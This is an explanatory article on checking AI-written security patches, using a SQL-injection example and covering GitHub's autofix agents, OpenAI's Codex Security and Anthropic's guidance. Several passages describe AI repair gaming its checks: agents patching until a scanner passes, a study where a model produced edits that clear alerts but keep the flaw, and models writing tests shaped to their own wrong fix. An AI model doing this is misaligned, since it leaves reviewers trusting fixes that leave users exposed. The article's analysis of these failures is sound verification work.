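# Written explanations and executable evidence as support for machine-generated software fixes

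## Two ways to support a proposed fix

Automated program repair uses software to correct faults in other software. The field is older than today's language models. *SoK* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025), a survey, covers 79 papers on repairing security holes alone, the earliest from 2006. Language models have since moved automated repair into everyday development. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading a repository, editing files and running commands. It can open a pull request, which is a proposed change with a title and a description. A person responsible for the project must then decide whether to merge the change into the program.

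Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners about how they decide whether to accept a change. Of these, 64.9% said they start with less trust in an AI-authored pull request than in a human one. If part of a change seemed probably fine but they could not verify it in time, 43.9% would block it if an AI wrote it, compared with 19.4% if a human did. When the author is human, 77.9% consider that person's track record. An agent has no comparable history in the project, so reviewers rely more on whatever is attached to the change.

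A proposed fix may come with a written explanation of what was wrong, what the fix changes and why the change is right. It may also come with executable evidence, which is anything a reviewer can rerun to get a result, such as a test, an exploit or a scan. Many fixes come with both.

### One fault and two fixes

AI Engineer's *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code* (2026), the written version of a talk by Eugene Yan of Anthropic, contains a convenient small case. A Python function looks up an order by its ID, which arrives from outside as text:

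```python
def get_order(cursor, order_id):
    sql = f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '{order_id}'"
    cursor.execute(sql)
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

The second line inserts the caller's text between two quotation marks in a command written in SQL, the database's language. The database receives a single string, and nothing in it marks where the programmer's command stops and the caller's text begins. A caller can therefore send text that changes the command, an attack called SQL injection. If the table holds orders 1001, 1002 and 1003, a caller who sends `1001` gets one row, but one who sends `' OR 1=1 --` gets all three. The quotation mark ends the quoted text early, `OR 1=1` adds a condition that is true of every row, and the two hyphens turn the leftover quotation mark into a comment.

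The standard repair is parameter binding. The SQL text becomes a constant with a placeholder, and the ID travels separately:

```python
def get_order(cursor, order_id):
    sql = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s"
    cursor.execute(sql, (order_id,))
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

A short written explanation of this fix could read:

> The handler inserted `order_id` into the SQL text, so a caller could end the string early and add a condition. The change passes `order_id` as a bound parameter, which the database treats as a value. Lookups by valid ID behave as before.

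The same fix could also come with things to run. The string `' OR 1=1 --` is a reproducer, an input or script that makes the bug happen; for a security hole, engineers also call it a proof of concept (PoC) or proof of vulnerability (PoV). Exploit replay means running the reproducer on the program before and after the fix to see whether it still works. Here the old handler returns three rows and the new one returns none. A regression test puts the same observation into the project permanently:

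```python
def test_injected_condition_matches_nothing(cursor):
    assert get_order(cursor, "' OR 1=1 --") == []
```

A regression test fails on the old handler, passes on the new one, and will fail again if somebody brings the old query back. A before-and-after trace records values or outputs from running the old and the fixed program on the same input. For this handler, it might list the SQL text that reaches the database and the number of rows returned.

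Now suppose the repair system had kept the old query and added one line above it:

```python
    order_id = order_id.replace("'", "", 1)
```

This deletes the first quotation mark in the caller's text. An explanation is just as easy to write:

> The handler inserted `order_id` into the SQL text, so a caller could end the string early with a quotation mark. The change removes the quotation mark before building the query, so an injected condition stays inside the string. Lookups by valid ID behave as before.

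This explanation reads no worse than the first, and it is accurate for the reproducer. Without its quotation mark, `' OR 1=1 --` is treated as an order number and matches nothing. But if a caller sends two quotation marks, the fix removes only one, and the other still lets the caller retrieve the whole table.

| Check | Old handler | Parameter binding | Deleting one quotation mark |
|---|---|---|---|
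| Rows returned for `' OR 1=1 --` (exploit replay) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Regression test above | fails | passes | passes |
| Existing tests (`1001` gives one row, `9999` gives none) | pass | pass | pass |
| End of the SQL text for `' OR 1=1 --` (trace) | `id = '' OR 1=1 --'` | `id = %s` | `id = ' OR 1=1 --'` |
| Rows returned for `'' OR 1=1 --` | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Lookup of an existing order with the ID `O'Neil-1` | error | finds it | misses it |

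The wrong fix passes exploit replay, the regression test and the existing tests, and a trace that records only row counts doesn't expose it either. A trace that includes the SQL text does, but only if the reader notices that the caller's words are still inside the command. The string with two quotation marks, in the fifth row, is harmless against the old handler because SQL reads a doubled quotation mark inside a string as one literal character. Someone collecting attacks on the old program would therefore have had no reason to keep it, and finding it requires attacking the fixed program.

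### What the basic check establishes

Write P for the faulty program, P′ for the same program with the fix applied, e for the reproducer and T for the existing tests. Let A(P, e) equal 1 if the exploit e succeeds on P and 0 if it does not. The check that most executable evidence amounts to is then:

> A(P, e) = 1, A(P′, e) = 0, and every test t in T passes on P′.

The first condition is easy to forget. If e never worked in the first place, its failure on P′ tells the reviewer nothing.

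A plausible fix is one that compiles and passes whatever checks were run. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, another survey of the field, include a warning in their definition that such a patch may leave the hole open because the validation was not thorough, for instance because it used only a few test cases. A correct fix removes the fault and otherwise keeps the program's intended behaviour. Li and colleagues split this into three requirements for a security patch: it fixes the given hole, introduces no new bugs or holes, and preserves the original function. In the notation above, the first requirement means that A(P′, x) = 0 for every input x that exploits the same hole, whereas the check tried only one such input.

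Researchers call the resulting failure overfitting, and it can happen without an attacker. *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (Noller and Gao, 2021) illustrates it with a C function that copies *n* characters and writes past the end of an array when *n* is too large. The function has three tests, and the right answer in all three happens to be 3. A repair tool can pass them all by making the loop stop at the third character. This removes the crash, but the function can no longer copy a longer string.

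Security repair is more exposed to this than ordinary bug fixing because it starts with less evidence. General repair tools usually work from a suite of tests, while Li and colleagues describe security repair tools as typically having a single PoC. They also cite an analysis in which about 12% of security patches were defective, even though projects had already accepted them.

For this reason, AI Engineer sets out a longer series of checks: replaying the original proof of concept, running the existing tests, having a fresh agent attack the patched code, and only then asking a person to approve the merge. The fresh agent's attack is the step that could catch the deleted quotation mark.

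### The argument for evidence that runs

A written explanation takes less work to produce than to check. As the example shows, a model that has written a wrong fix can immediately write a justification for it, and a reviewer has to return to the code and redo the reasoning to check it. Better prose makes the explanation less useful for telling the two fixes apart. A test takes effort to write, but anyone can then rerun it with almost no effort. Its result does not depend on how persuasive the author was, and it can still catch regressions long after the fix is merged.

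Developers' stated preferences also favor executable evidence. Noller and Gao surveyed 103 practitioners in 2021, before coding agents were common, and 80% agreed that additional artifacts such as test cases would raise their trust in automatically generated patches. Tests were what they were most willing to supply and to receive. In the 2026 survey by Rahman and colleagues, only 8.8% said an explanation or a pull request description is what most often satisfies them that they have verified an AI-authored change. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." Reading the description for intent also fell in respondents' ranking of where review time goes, while running the code locally rose.

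That last remark is also a reason to doubt tests, if the model wrote them. The share of respondents who named test coverage as sufficient was 41.0% for human changes and 23.8% for AI-authored ones, while the share who named their own reasoning through the critical cases rose from 28.5% to 55.2%. Yet more respondents said they run or inspect tests when the change comes from an AI (65.0% against 52.1%). These figures are self-reported, but they don't contradict each other, because a reviewer can want to see the tests and still not consider them sufficient.

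### The argument for text

A test covers only the inputs it runs. The regression test for `get_order` does not show what caused the leak, whether an unknown ID should produce an empty list or an error, whether other handlers in the service build their queries the same way, or what the project gives up by choosing this repair over another. Adding more tests of `get_order` would not show how the other handlers build their queries.

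A written explanation can also include a claim about every input at once, such as "The SQL text no longer depends on what the caller sends." A reviewer can confirm this by reading three lines of code, whereas no finite set of test strings can establish it. The matching claim for the wrong fix would be that no caller can get a quotation mark into the query, and a reviewer who tries to confirm it will soon notice the `1` at the end of the added line, which makes it false. An explanation from an unreliable author can therefore still be useful if it includes a general claim that a reviewer can check. The explanation of the wrong fix quoted above included no such claim.

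Some information relevant to a fix is not in the code. In AI Engineer's account, a human reviewer lowered the assessed likelihood of an attack on the order service because a firewall blocks SQL injection and only internal staff can reach the service. Those facts were in design documents or people's memories.

Developers ask what causes a bug. *AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) describes a fix that Microsoft's Copilot agent proposed in the public repository of .NET, the company's programming platform. The lead developer was not satisfied with the patch and asked, "what causes us to get into this situation in the first place?" The paper also cites an earlier survey in which over 85% of developers considered it important that a debugging technique can give its rationale.

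Their own tool, AutoCodeSherpa, writes explanations that can be run. It explains a bug by three conditions: which inputs trigger it, what goes wrong inside the program, and what wrong result comes out. The first and last become a property-based test, which generates many inputs of a described kind and checks a stated property on each. The middle one becomes a logical expression to evaluate at a particular line. For `get_order`, the input condition might describe strings that close the quotation early, and the property might be that the handler returns no rows for them. These strings would include `x' OR 'a'='a`, on which the quote-deleting handler sends malformed SQL and crashes, so running the explanation would expose the wrong fix. In their experiments the three conditions were accurate in 85.7%, 79.7% and 79.0% of cases, and the tests rejected 123% more incorrect patches than the best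 competing method. Because each condition was wrong in about one case out of five or seven, a person still needs to read the explanation, but can also run it.

### Explanations as aids to checking

Research on AI-assisted decisions, most of it about tasks far from programming, offers a general account of when explanations help. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's advice. Its main example is a maze. If an AI says only that a way through exists, a person must trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can quickly trace it. The same holds for NP-complete problems, a large class of hard computational problems where finding a solution may take exponential time but checking one is quick. For a single decision, it doesn't matter whether the explanation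 reflects how the AI reached its answer.

Fok and Weld tabulate 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies. In five, the explanations let people check the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others, the explanations did not allow checking and the team did no better. The remaining three showed a gain that also appeared without any explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves when they already knew the results.

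Even in the maze example, checking a path can prove only that a way through exists, since a path that runs into a wall does not rule out others. Exploit replay, by contrast, can prove only that a fix is wrong, which it does when the exploit still works. If the exploit fails, the fix may still be wrong.

The effort needed to check a suggestion matters, as well as whether it can be checked at all. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to pick the right exit from a maze out of four with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. They measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. In one experiment, some participants saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze and others got the same path in words ("left, left, up, right"). Overreliance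 was lower with highlighting than with written directions, which did no better than a suggestion with no explanation. Compared with a suggestion alone, highlighting helped only in the hardest mazes. Paying people 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent also reduced overreliance, which fits the researchers' view that people weigh the effort of checking against the ease of accepting the suggestion.

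Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, tried something similar with code. Seventeen participants, most of them students, judged AI-written Python, and eight of them had an editor that continuously displayed the program's runtime values. All six failures to judge the code properly came from the nine without the display. One of those nine cited the code's comments as a key reason for choosing it, but a comment wrongly stated that the function resolved ties alphabetically. With so few people, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the result is only suggestive. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) nonetheless makes it a design rule for agents that verifying should be easier than accepting blindly, and grades the maze experiments as strong evidence for the rule. That evidence is strong for mazes,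 where tracing a path completely settles whether an answer is right, but a passing test seldom settles whether a fix is right.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, dispute the theory itself. They start from an ideal reasoner who draws every possible inference from the case X and the AI's prediction Ŷ. An explanation Z computed from X and Ŷ adds nothing for such a reasoner, so R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ), where R is the best expected score attainable with the given information. Such an explanation can therefore help only by compensating for human limits, for example by drawing attention to the right part of the case or prompting people to use their own knowledge. On this view, verifiability corresponds to usefulness only where the explanation directly reveals the true answer.

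Their reanalysis of a study on spotting fake hotel reviews gives the objection some support. Highlighting influential words raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, although highlighted words do not verify anything. But highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, so most of the gain is unlikely to have come from the content of the explanation. Fok and Weld had counted the same study as a failure because they used a stricter standard, which required the person and the AI together to outperform the AI alone. The two sides largely agree about the overall evidence, since Guo and colleagues themselves cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

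Their argument applies rather well to software fixes. Most of the explanation of the parameter-binding fix follows from the code, as does every test result. But reviewers are not ideal reasoners, so they still benefit from a test run, which saves them from working out the result, and from a good explanation, which saves them a search. For example, a note that the refund handler builds its query the same way would not help verify the fix to `get_order`, but it would point the reviewer to a second place to look, which neither the exploit replay nor the regression test could do.

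## GitHub's autofix, from a written explanation to a rerun scanner

GitHub's code scanning service searches repositories for security holes. Its main engine, CodeQL, turns source code into a database and runs queries over it, each written to find one kind of fault. CodeQL does not run the program itself. When a query finds a match, the developer sees an alert. Since 2024 GitHub has also offered AI-written fixes for these alerts. At first the fixes came with only an explanation, but since 2026 they have also included the result of a second scan.

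### A suggestion with an explanation

GitHub released the first version in public beta in March 2024 as code scanning autofix, and now calls it Copilot Autofix. According to the launch announcement, *Found means fixed*, the developer gets an explanation in natural language and a preview of the code change, which they can accept, edit or dismiss.

GitHub's *Fixing security vulnerabilities with AI* (2024) explains how the software produces both. For a SQL injection like the one in `get_order`, the alert marks the line that builds the query and shows one or more paths by which outside data can reach it. The software assembles a prompt from the alert message, the code along those paths, and CodeQL's help text for this kind of vulnerability, which usually includes an example of vulnerable code and its fix. The model replies with instructions for fixing the problem, the code edits, and a list of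 any new packages the fix needs.

Before showing the result, the software checks that the edited code parses, that its names and types make sense, and that any new package exists and has no known security holes. These checks don't test whether the fix works, and the developer usually doesn't get a regression test either. GitHub acknowledges that a project's test suite may also need edits. But because prompts had to stay short, GitHub gave the model only the places most likely to need a change, and the model could edit nothing else.

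Because the explanation and the edits come from the same model response, a misunderstanding of the bug is likely to affect both. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PredicateFix*, give an example from Apache Cassandra, a database. Its remote-management server accepted any type of object as login credentials, which could let attackers run their own code. The developers fixed this by adding one setting that allows only text. Given the alert, its description and the surrounding code, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote that the existing configuration might include "potentially dangerous attributes" and deleted a setting that the program needed. The explanation sounds reasonable to anyone who does not know which setting was missing. When the researchers added CodeQL's documentation to the prompt, GPT-4o chose a setting that works only in Java 10 or later, but Cassandra had to support Java 8.

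### An agent that reruns the scanner

Agentic autofix entered public preview in July 2026. A developer starts it by assigning an alert to Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. According to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview*, the agent explores relevant files across the repository, writes a fix and reruns CodeQL to check whether the alert is gone. If necessary, it revises the fix and tries again. It then opens a draft pull request, typically two to four minutes after the start, that summarizes the fix, explains why it closes the alert and lists the validation steps.

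For `get_order`, the description might read:

> The fix passes `order_id` to the database as a bound parameter. This closes the alert because the SQL text no longer contains caller input. The alert no longer appeared when CodeQL was rerun on the changed branch.

The first two sentences are a written explanation, and the third reports executable evidence, which a reviewer who doubts it can check by running the scan again. GitHub's *Resolving code scanning alerts* adds that the reviewer can read the agent's session log and request changes by commenting on the pull request. If the agent could not validate its fix, or suspects that the alert was a false alarm, it says so in the pull request. This is useful because it warns the reviewer that the usual evidence is missing.

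GitHub still offers both modes. According to its *About autofix for code scanning*, assigning an alert starts the agent if Copilot's cloud agent is available. Otherwise, it starts the older mode, Copilot Autofix, which makes a single suggestion for the developer to review and apply. Copilot Autofix needs no Copilot subscription and is free for public repositories, whereas each agent session uses paid credits. In September 2026, GitHub extended the agent to code quality findings, such as maintainability problems, and let developers assign up to 25 at once (*Remediate Code Quality findings with agentic autofix*, 2026).

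The older mode can also include a second scan, but only after the developer commits the suggestion. Code scanning then runs on the pull request, and GitHub's notes on the feature advise checking that the alert is resolved before merging. With the agent, the scan runs before a person sees the fix, so reviewers don't see suggestions that plainly fail. But because the agent revises its work until the scan comes back clean, a clean result is less informative than it would be for a fix written without that target. The same problem affects repair tools that work towards passing a fixed set of tests.

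### What a cleared alert proves

CodeQL uses taint tracking to find vulnerabilities such as SQL injection. A query defines sources, where untrusted data enters the program, and sinks, where that data could do harm. CodeQL follows the data through assignments and function calls and raises an alert if the data can reach a sink without passing through code that the query treats as making it safe. In `get_order`, the source is the caller's order ID and the sink is the SQL text passed to the database. Parameter binding removes the path between them because it makes the SQL text a constant.

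Write S(P, q) = 1 if query q raises the alert on program P, and 0 if it does not. The check is then:

> S(P, q) = 1 and S(P′, q) = 0.

Rerunning the scanner has one clear advantage over exploit replay, which tries a single input, because taint tracking follows the path whatever value the caller sends. The quote-deleting fix passed the replay, but the rest of the caller's text still reached the SQL command. An analysis that treats the result of a text replacement as untrusted would keep the alert open, showing that the fix was inadequate.

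However, S(P′, q) = 0 means only that the new code no longer matches the query. The Cassandra alert shows how such code could still be unsafe. The CodeQL rule, which Xiao and colleagues print, looks for either of two settings by name, but does not check the value or whether the project's version of Java supports the setting. Deleting the existing configuration, GPT-4o's first mistake, would therefore probably have left the alert open, so a rerun would have caught it. But a rerun could well have missed a fix that used the right name with a useless value.

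Xiao and colleagues also measured how often a patch that clears an alert is a good fix. They took 117 real security holes that CodeQL could detect and had six language models from 2024 and early 2025 try to repair them, with and without help from the researchers' own tool. They counted the patches that cleared the alert, then read them and rejected those that removed or broke existing functions. Without the tool, GPT-4o cleared 70 alerts, and 59 of those patches passed this review. Across all the models, about 85% of the patches that cleared an alert passed. The true share of correct fixes could be lower, because the researchers checked for lost functions but did not attack the patched programs. Human developers also clear alerts by accident. While assembling the 117 cases, the researchers discarded 13 commits in which an irrelevant change had cleared the alert.

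Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) ran a harsher test in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*. They asked a model for ordinary-looking edits that would clear the alert but keep the flaw. Within three attempts, the model produced at least one such edit for 26.2% of 172 flows that CodeQL had detected. This is not an error rate for autofix, because an agent trying to fix the flaw should produce such edits far less often.

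Results look better for static-analysis warnings in general. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) tested an agent on such warnings, including one about a date formatter that is unsafe when several threads share it. In a hand-checked sample, 251 of 259 plausible fixes were correct, excluding warnings that the agent had misclassified as real or false. One likely reason is that the flagged pattern is often the defect itself, so removing it fixes the problem. A security alert more often points to a defect that depends on what an attacker can send. A rerun is therefore probably better evidence of a correct fix for the code quality findings that GitHub added in September than for the security alerts it started with.

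GitHub's internal evaluation of Copilot Autofix also runs the project's own tests. GitHub counted a fix as successful only if it removed the alert, introduced no new alerts, caused no syntax errors and left every test outcome unchanged. The first collection had over 1,400 JavaScript and TypeScript alerts, all in code that tests covered, and GitHub now uses more than 2,300 alerts. The tests can catch a patch that clears an alert by deleting a feature, but they provide little evidence that the vulnerability is gone, because their outcomes were the same while it was present. A fix that meets all four conditions is plausible, and GitHub's staff also check some fixes by hand. None of the four conditions involves attacking the program, whereas products such as OpenAI's Codex Security replay an exploit.

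The agent reruns CodeQL with the standard set of code-scanning queries. GitHub acknowledges that it therefore cannot confirm fixes for alerts from custom queries, which organisations write for their own code, or from "security-extended", a larger optional set. GitHub also does not guarantee the quality of fixes for alerts from other companies' scanners. In its launch announcement, GitHub had promised more broadly that the agent "reruns the original analysis" before opening a pull request.

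If the agent's rerun omits the query that raised the alert, the first half of the check fails because the rerun would have found nothing in the old program either. A clean result is then no evidence that the fix works, just as it would mean nothing if an exploit that never worked failed on the new program. Scanning the pull request with the configuration that raised the alert avoids this problem, and a repository can set code scanning to do so automatically.

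### Speed and acceptance

Most of GitHub's published figures concern speed. A second announcement from 2024, also titled *Found means fixed*, gives median times from the public beta. These are based on customer data from May to July that year, covering new CodeQL alerts in pull requests.

| Type of alert | Committing the Autofix suggestion | Fixing by hand |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28 minutes | 1.5 hours |
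| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's script runs in another user's browser) | 22 minutes | almost 3 hours |
| SQL injection | 18 minutes | 3.7 hours |

GitHub let developers choose between the two methods instead of assigning them one. Developers probably committed suggestions most readily where the fix was simple and fixed the harder alerts by hand, so some of the difference between the methods may come from the difficulty of the alerts.

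In a 2026 post, GitHub credits Autofix with fixing more than 460,000 alerts in 2025, in an average of 0.66 hours compared with 1.29 hours without it. That is about twice as fast, while the beta figures suggested three times as fast, but the newer figures are averages and the older ones are medians. GitHub does not explain how it obtained the newer figures. Deciding which fixes to credit to Autofix also involves judgement. In December, GitHub (2025) changed its method for calculating how much of a suggestion went into a fix, and recalculated past figures on customers' dashboards.

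A measurement of how quickly alerts close, however accurate, doesn't show whether the fixes are correct, because a wrong fix that satisfies the scanner also closes the alert. For example, a developer can commit the deletion of one quotation mark at least as quickly as a change to parameter binding.

Acceptance has a similar weakness. At launch, GitHub reported that suggestions fixed more than two-thirds of the vulnerabilities found "with little or no editing", a measure of how much work remained for the developer. GitHub recorded how many suggestions developers committed unchanged or dismissed, but not the prompts or the model's replies, since these could contain private code. A high rate of unchanged commits could mean that the fixes were good or that developers did not check them closely. The maze experiments on overreliance give some reason to worry that developers did not check.

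### What people write when they explain a patch

Before language models, repair tools usually delivered a patch with no text. In 2019, Liang, Hou and colleagues argued in *How to Explain a Patch* that this was a mistake, because somebody has to review a patch even if it passes the tests, and a bare patch is hard to understand. They also cited earlier work which found that open-source projects tended to reject patches when contributors had communicated too little.

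Researchers read 300 merged bug-fixing pull requests from six open-source Java projects to find out what a tool should write. They found five elements, which the table compares with what GitHub provides.

| Element | Share of the 300 | Counterpart in GitHub's output |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence: what goes wrong | 75.7% | Description of this kind of hole |
| Condition: when it happens | 48.3% | Path that outside data can take |
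| Position: where the fault is | 43.0% | Location in the alert |
| Change: how the patch repairs it | 37.0% | Explanation or pull request summary |
| Cause: why the fault occurs there | 22.3% | Explanation of the problem |

The figure for position is the sum of the counts for the six projects, which do not match the paper's printed total of 31.7%. Almost 70% of the pull requests had two or three elements, and only six had all five. When developers described the change, they summarised it in general terms 86.4% of the time, since the reviewer could already see the edited lines.

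People wrote mainly about how the program behaved. In one pull request from the sample, for a library of Java utility classes, a contributor explained that a negative repeat count should give an empty string but caused an error. A reviewer could turn that sentence directly into a test, because it contains a condition and a consequence. GitHub's output is strongest at locating the fault and explaining the repair, but its account of the behaviour comes from general knowledge of the type of security hole and a path through the code. For `get_order`, the equivalent sentence would be that a caller who sends `' OR 1=1 --` receives all three orders. Neither mode has to supply that sentence. To write it, somebody would have to construct the input and, to be sure of the result, run the program.

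The study is weaker as evidence of what reviewers need. Liang and colleagues assumed that a merged pull request had an adequate explanation, and did not compare merged requests with rejected ones. They also excluded requests described only as "Commit" or "Bug fix", although the projects had merged those too. Core developers wrote about half of the sample, and they could leave out the cause because their reviewers knew the code and often knew them. An agent cannot count on such trust, and its descriptions do not always match its code.

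The agent's pull request also has to explain why the alert closes, but that explanation may not show that the vulnerability is fixed. For example, "CodeQL no longer finds a path to the query" could be true of a bad fix. "The SQL text no longer contains caller input" explains why the vulnerability is gone, and a reviewer can confirm it from the code without relying on the scanner.

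## OpenAI's Codex Security and fixes delivered with tests and an exploit check

Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for finding and fixing security holes, attacks the running program where it can, whereas GitHub's agent can clear an alert without running the program it repairs. Static application security testing (SAST) tools, such as CodeQL, only read code. In *Why Codex Security doesn't include SAST*, OpenAI argues that finding that "a check exists" is not enough, and that the tool should find out whether the invariant, the property the check is meant to guarantee, holds. The quote-deleting version of `get_order` contains a check on the caller's text, but the caller can still change the SQL command. OpenAI considers nothing better than a complete working exploit for showing that a hole is real.

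### From an accepted finding to a patch

According to OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings*, a developer opens a finding that the team has accepted and asks for a patch. Codex reproduces the issue or validates it some other way "when feasible". It then writes the fix and a regression test to a separate patch file, leaving the developer's copy of the code unchanged.

The developer reads every changed source and test file before applying the patch. OpenAI advises rejecting broad refactors, unrelated cleanup and changes that weaken another security control. The developer selects "Verify fix" only after applying the patch. This order has a small advantage, because a developer who has not yet seen passing checks has less reason to skim the code.

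Developers can also start from the command line with a finding from elsewhere, such as a ticket or a security advisory. OpenAI asks them to include whatever they know about it. For `get_order`, the request might contain:

> The source is `order_id`, from the orders API, and the sink is `cursor.execute`. An attacker who sends `' OR 1=1 --` receives every order. The expected invariant is that the SQL text does not depend on what the caller sends.

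The text here comes before the fix and guides it. The last item matters most, because a request that only required `' OR 1=1 --` to return no rows would still allow the quote-deleting fix. Codex can search the repository for missing technical details, but OpenAI wants it to ask before guessing a product policy or an intended invariant, since these may not be clear from the code.

### What "Verify fix" runs

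OpenAI lists five kinds of check. The table shows how each would apply to the quote-deleting fix. The inputs are illustrative, since OpenAI does not specify how Codex picks them.

| Check | Possible version for `get_order` | Quote-deleting fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original reproducer or strongest available exploit check | `' OR 1=1 --` returns nothing | passes |
| Focused regression coverage | the test delivered with the patch | passes |
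| Legitimate-behaviour checks | `1001` and `O'Neil-1` each return their order | fails on `O'Neil-1` |
| Nearby bypass checks | `'' OR 1=1 --` returns nothing | fails |
| Relevant repository tests | `1001` returns one row, `9999` none | passes |

The legitimate-behaviour and bypass checks go beyond replaying the exploit and running the existing tests. Write N for the nearby attacks that Codex tries and L for the legitimate inputs. Verification then adds two conditions:

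> A(P′, x) = 0 for every x in N, and P′ gives the intended result for every input in L.

A correct fix satisfies both conditions for all attacks on the hole and all legitimate inputs, so the usefulness of the checks depends on how well N and L represent those attacks and inputs. If L contains only `1001`, the wrong fix passes. If N contains only `x' OR 'a'='a`, the wrong fix produces a database error and no rows, so a check that only counts leaked rows will pass it. Codex would have to study the patched code to include the string with two quotation marks.

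### Why a verified finding stays open

Even after all five checks pass, OpenAI tells the developer to review the commands, the results and the "remaining proof gap", then either close the finding with an accurate reason or keep it open for more work. One practical reason to leave this decision to a person is that the checks run on the developer's local copy. The patch still has to go through the team's normal review and release, and users have the vulnerable version until then.

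The proof gap is whatever the checks have left unproved. OpenAI's instructions for the earlier validation step, in a copy on Verified Skill, use the same term. If Codex cannot validate a finding, it must record what it tried, what remains uncertain and the exact proof gap. After a fix to `get_order`, such a statement might read:

> The replay used a test database with three orders. No check covered the refund handler, which builds its query in the same way.

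Most written explanations give reasons why a fix is right. This one identifies what the executable evidence does not cover, and its second sentence gives the reviewer something to check next. However, Codex can list only the gaps it has identified. If it missed the possibility of a second quotation mark, the list will omit it, so a short list may mean that the checks were thorough or that Codex overlooked something.

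### Findings with nothing to replay

Some findings never get a reproducer. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes testing findings in an isolated environment "where possible". If the customer sets up an environment tailored to the project, Codex can test against the running system and create working exploits. The quality of the evidence therefore depends partly on the customer's preparation, which may be hard for a service that relies on cloud systems or large data stores.

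Without a working exploit, the first condition of the basic check, A(P, e) = 1, is unproved, though the finding may still be real. OpenAI's phrase "strongest available exploit check" covers this case but sets no minimum standard for the check.

For `get_order`, suppose that no database is available. Codex could replace the database cursor with an object that only records the SQL text:

```python
class RecordingCursor:
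    def execute(self, sql, params=None):
        self.sql = sql
    def fetchall(self):
        return []

def test_sql_text_ignores_order_id():
    first, second = RecordingCursor(), RecordingCursor()
    get_order(first, "1001")
    get_order(second, "' OR 1=1 --")
    assert first.sql == second.sql
```

The old handler fails this test and parameter binding passes it. The quote-deleting fix fails because the SQL text still contains the order ID. The substitute test distinguishes the two fixes, which replaying the original exploit did not. But it cannot show that the old handler let anyone read other customers' orders, and it would reject a safe handler that escaped every quotation mark correctly. A check can be good evidence about a fix even if it is weak evidence that a vulnerability exists, so the reviewer needs to know which check ran as well as its result.

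### One agent writing the fix and the test

Codex writes both the patch and its regression test. If it attributes the fault in `get_order` to the first quotation mark, it may delete that mark and then write a test that the deletion works. The test passes and looks to a reviewer like separate confirmation of the fix.

A reproducer from the original scan or from an outside report is less exposed to this problem because it existed before the patch, so Codex cannot have shaped it to suit the fix. Codex can still write a patch that is fitted to that particular reproducer.

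The problem is greatest when Codex runs as part of CI/CD, the automated process that builds and tests each change. OpenAI recommends a single run that scans a change, fixes every finding, writes the tests and verifies the results. In its example prompt, OpenAI tells Codex to continue until each finding has a verified fix or an explanation of why it could not be fixed. The run returns the scan results, patches, tests, verification commands and remaining failures. OpenAI does not specify whether a fresh agent verifies the results, in this mode or in the interactive one.

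The reviewer can at least check that the new test detects the old fault. OpenAI's list for "Verify fix" covers the patched program only. If the handler is in `orders.py` and the test is in a separate file, three commands run the new test on the old code:

```
git stash push -- orders.py
pytest test_orders.py
git stash pop
```

The first command restores the old handler, and the last brings back the fix. A test that passes in between does not detect the fault. This procedure exposes tests that check the wrong thing, but it does not catch the quote-deleting fix, because that fix's test correctly fails on the old handler.

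Catching that kind of fix may require reading the code. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), a comparison of coding agents by the security research group Team Atlanta, has a separate category for patches that pass every automated check, including a replay of the crash, but do not correctly fix the vulnerability. Sorting the patches took so much manual work that the team ran each configuration only once.

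### The checks Anthropic recommends

In a talk that AI Engineer wrote up, Anthropic's Eugene Yan recommends a series of checks that overlaps with OpenAI's list. Yan and his colleague Henna Dattani give more detail in Anthropic's guide, which traeai's *使用大语言模型保障源代码安全* reprints in English.

In the guide, whoever makes the fix, human or model, first writes a test that fails on the existing code, then changes the code until the test passes. Yan and Dattani warn that without such a test, it can be hard to prove afterwards that the bug was real. Writing the test first also prevents anyone from fitting it to a finished patch, although a model that writes both the test and the patch may still misunderstand the bug in both.

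The checks then run from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | What it catches |
|---|---|
| The patch builds and the new tests pass | Code that does not compile or fails its own test |
| The original exploit no longer works | Ineffective patches |
| The original test suite still passes | Broken or over-restrictive patches |
| A fresh agent attacks the patched code | Incomplete patches |

One penetration tester told Yan and Dattani that generated patches were inconsistent until the model had to rerun the exploit against each one. Patch quality then "jumped", according to the tester, though the account includes no numbers.

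The fresh agent is the clearest difference from OpenAI's published workflow. To confirm a finding, Yan and Dattani give a second agent only the codebase and either the exploit or the written finding, because an agent that sees the first agent's reasoning may simply agree with it. Across the teams they worked with, telling the second agent to disprove each finding roughly halved the rate of non-exploitable findings, and requiring it to build a working exploit brought the false positive rate to near zero. These results are informal, and the guide has no equivalent figures for patches. Still, an agent attacking a patch could be misled in the same way by the patch author's explanation of why it works.

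OpenAI's list includes a separate check of legitimate behaviour, which Anthropic's lacks. One team told Yan and Dattani that its most common problem was patches so restrictive that they broke connections with other services. The original test suite catches this only if it already has a test for the connection. In the `get_order` example, the existing tests use only `1001` and `9999`, so a fix that rejected every ID containing a letter would pass, even if some valid IDs contain letters.

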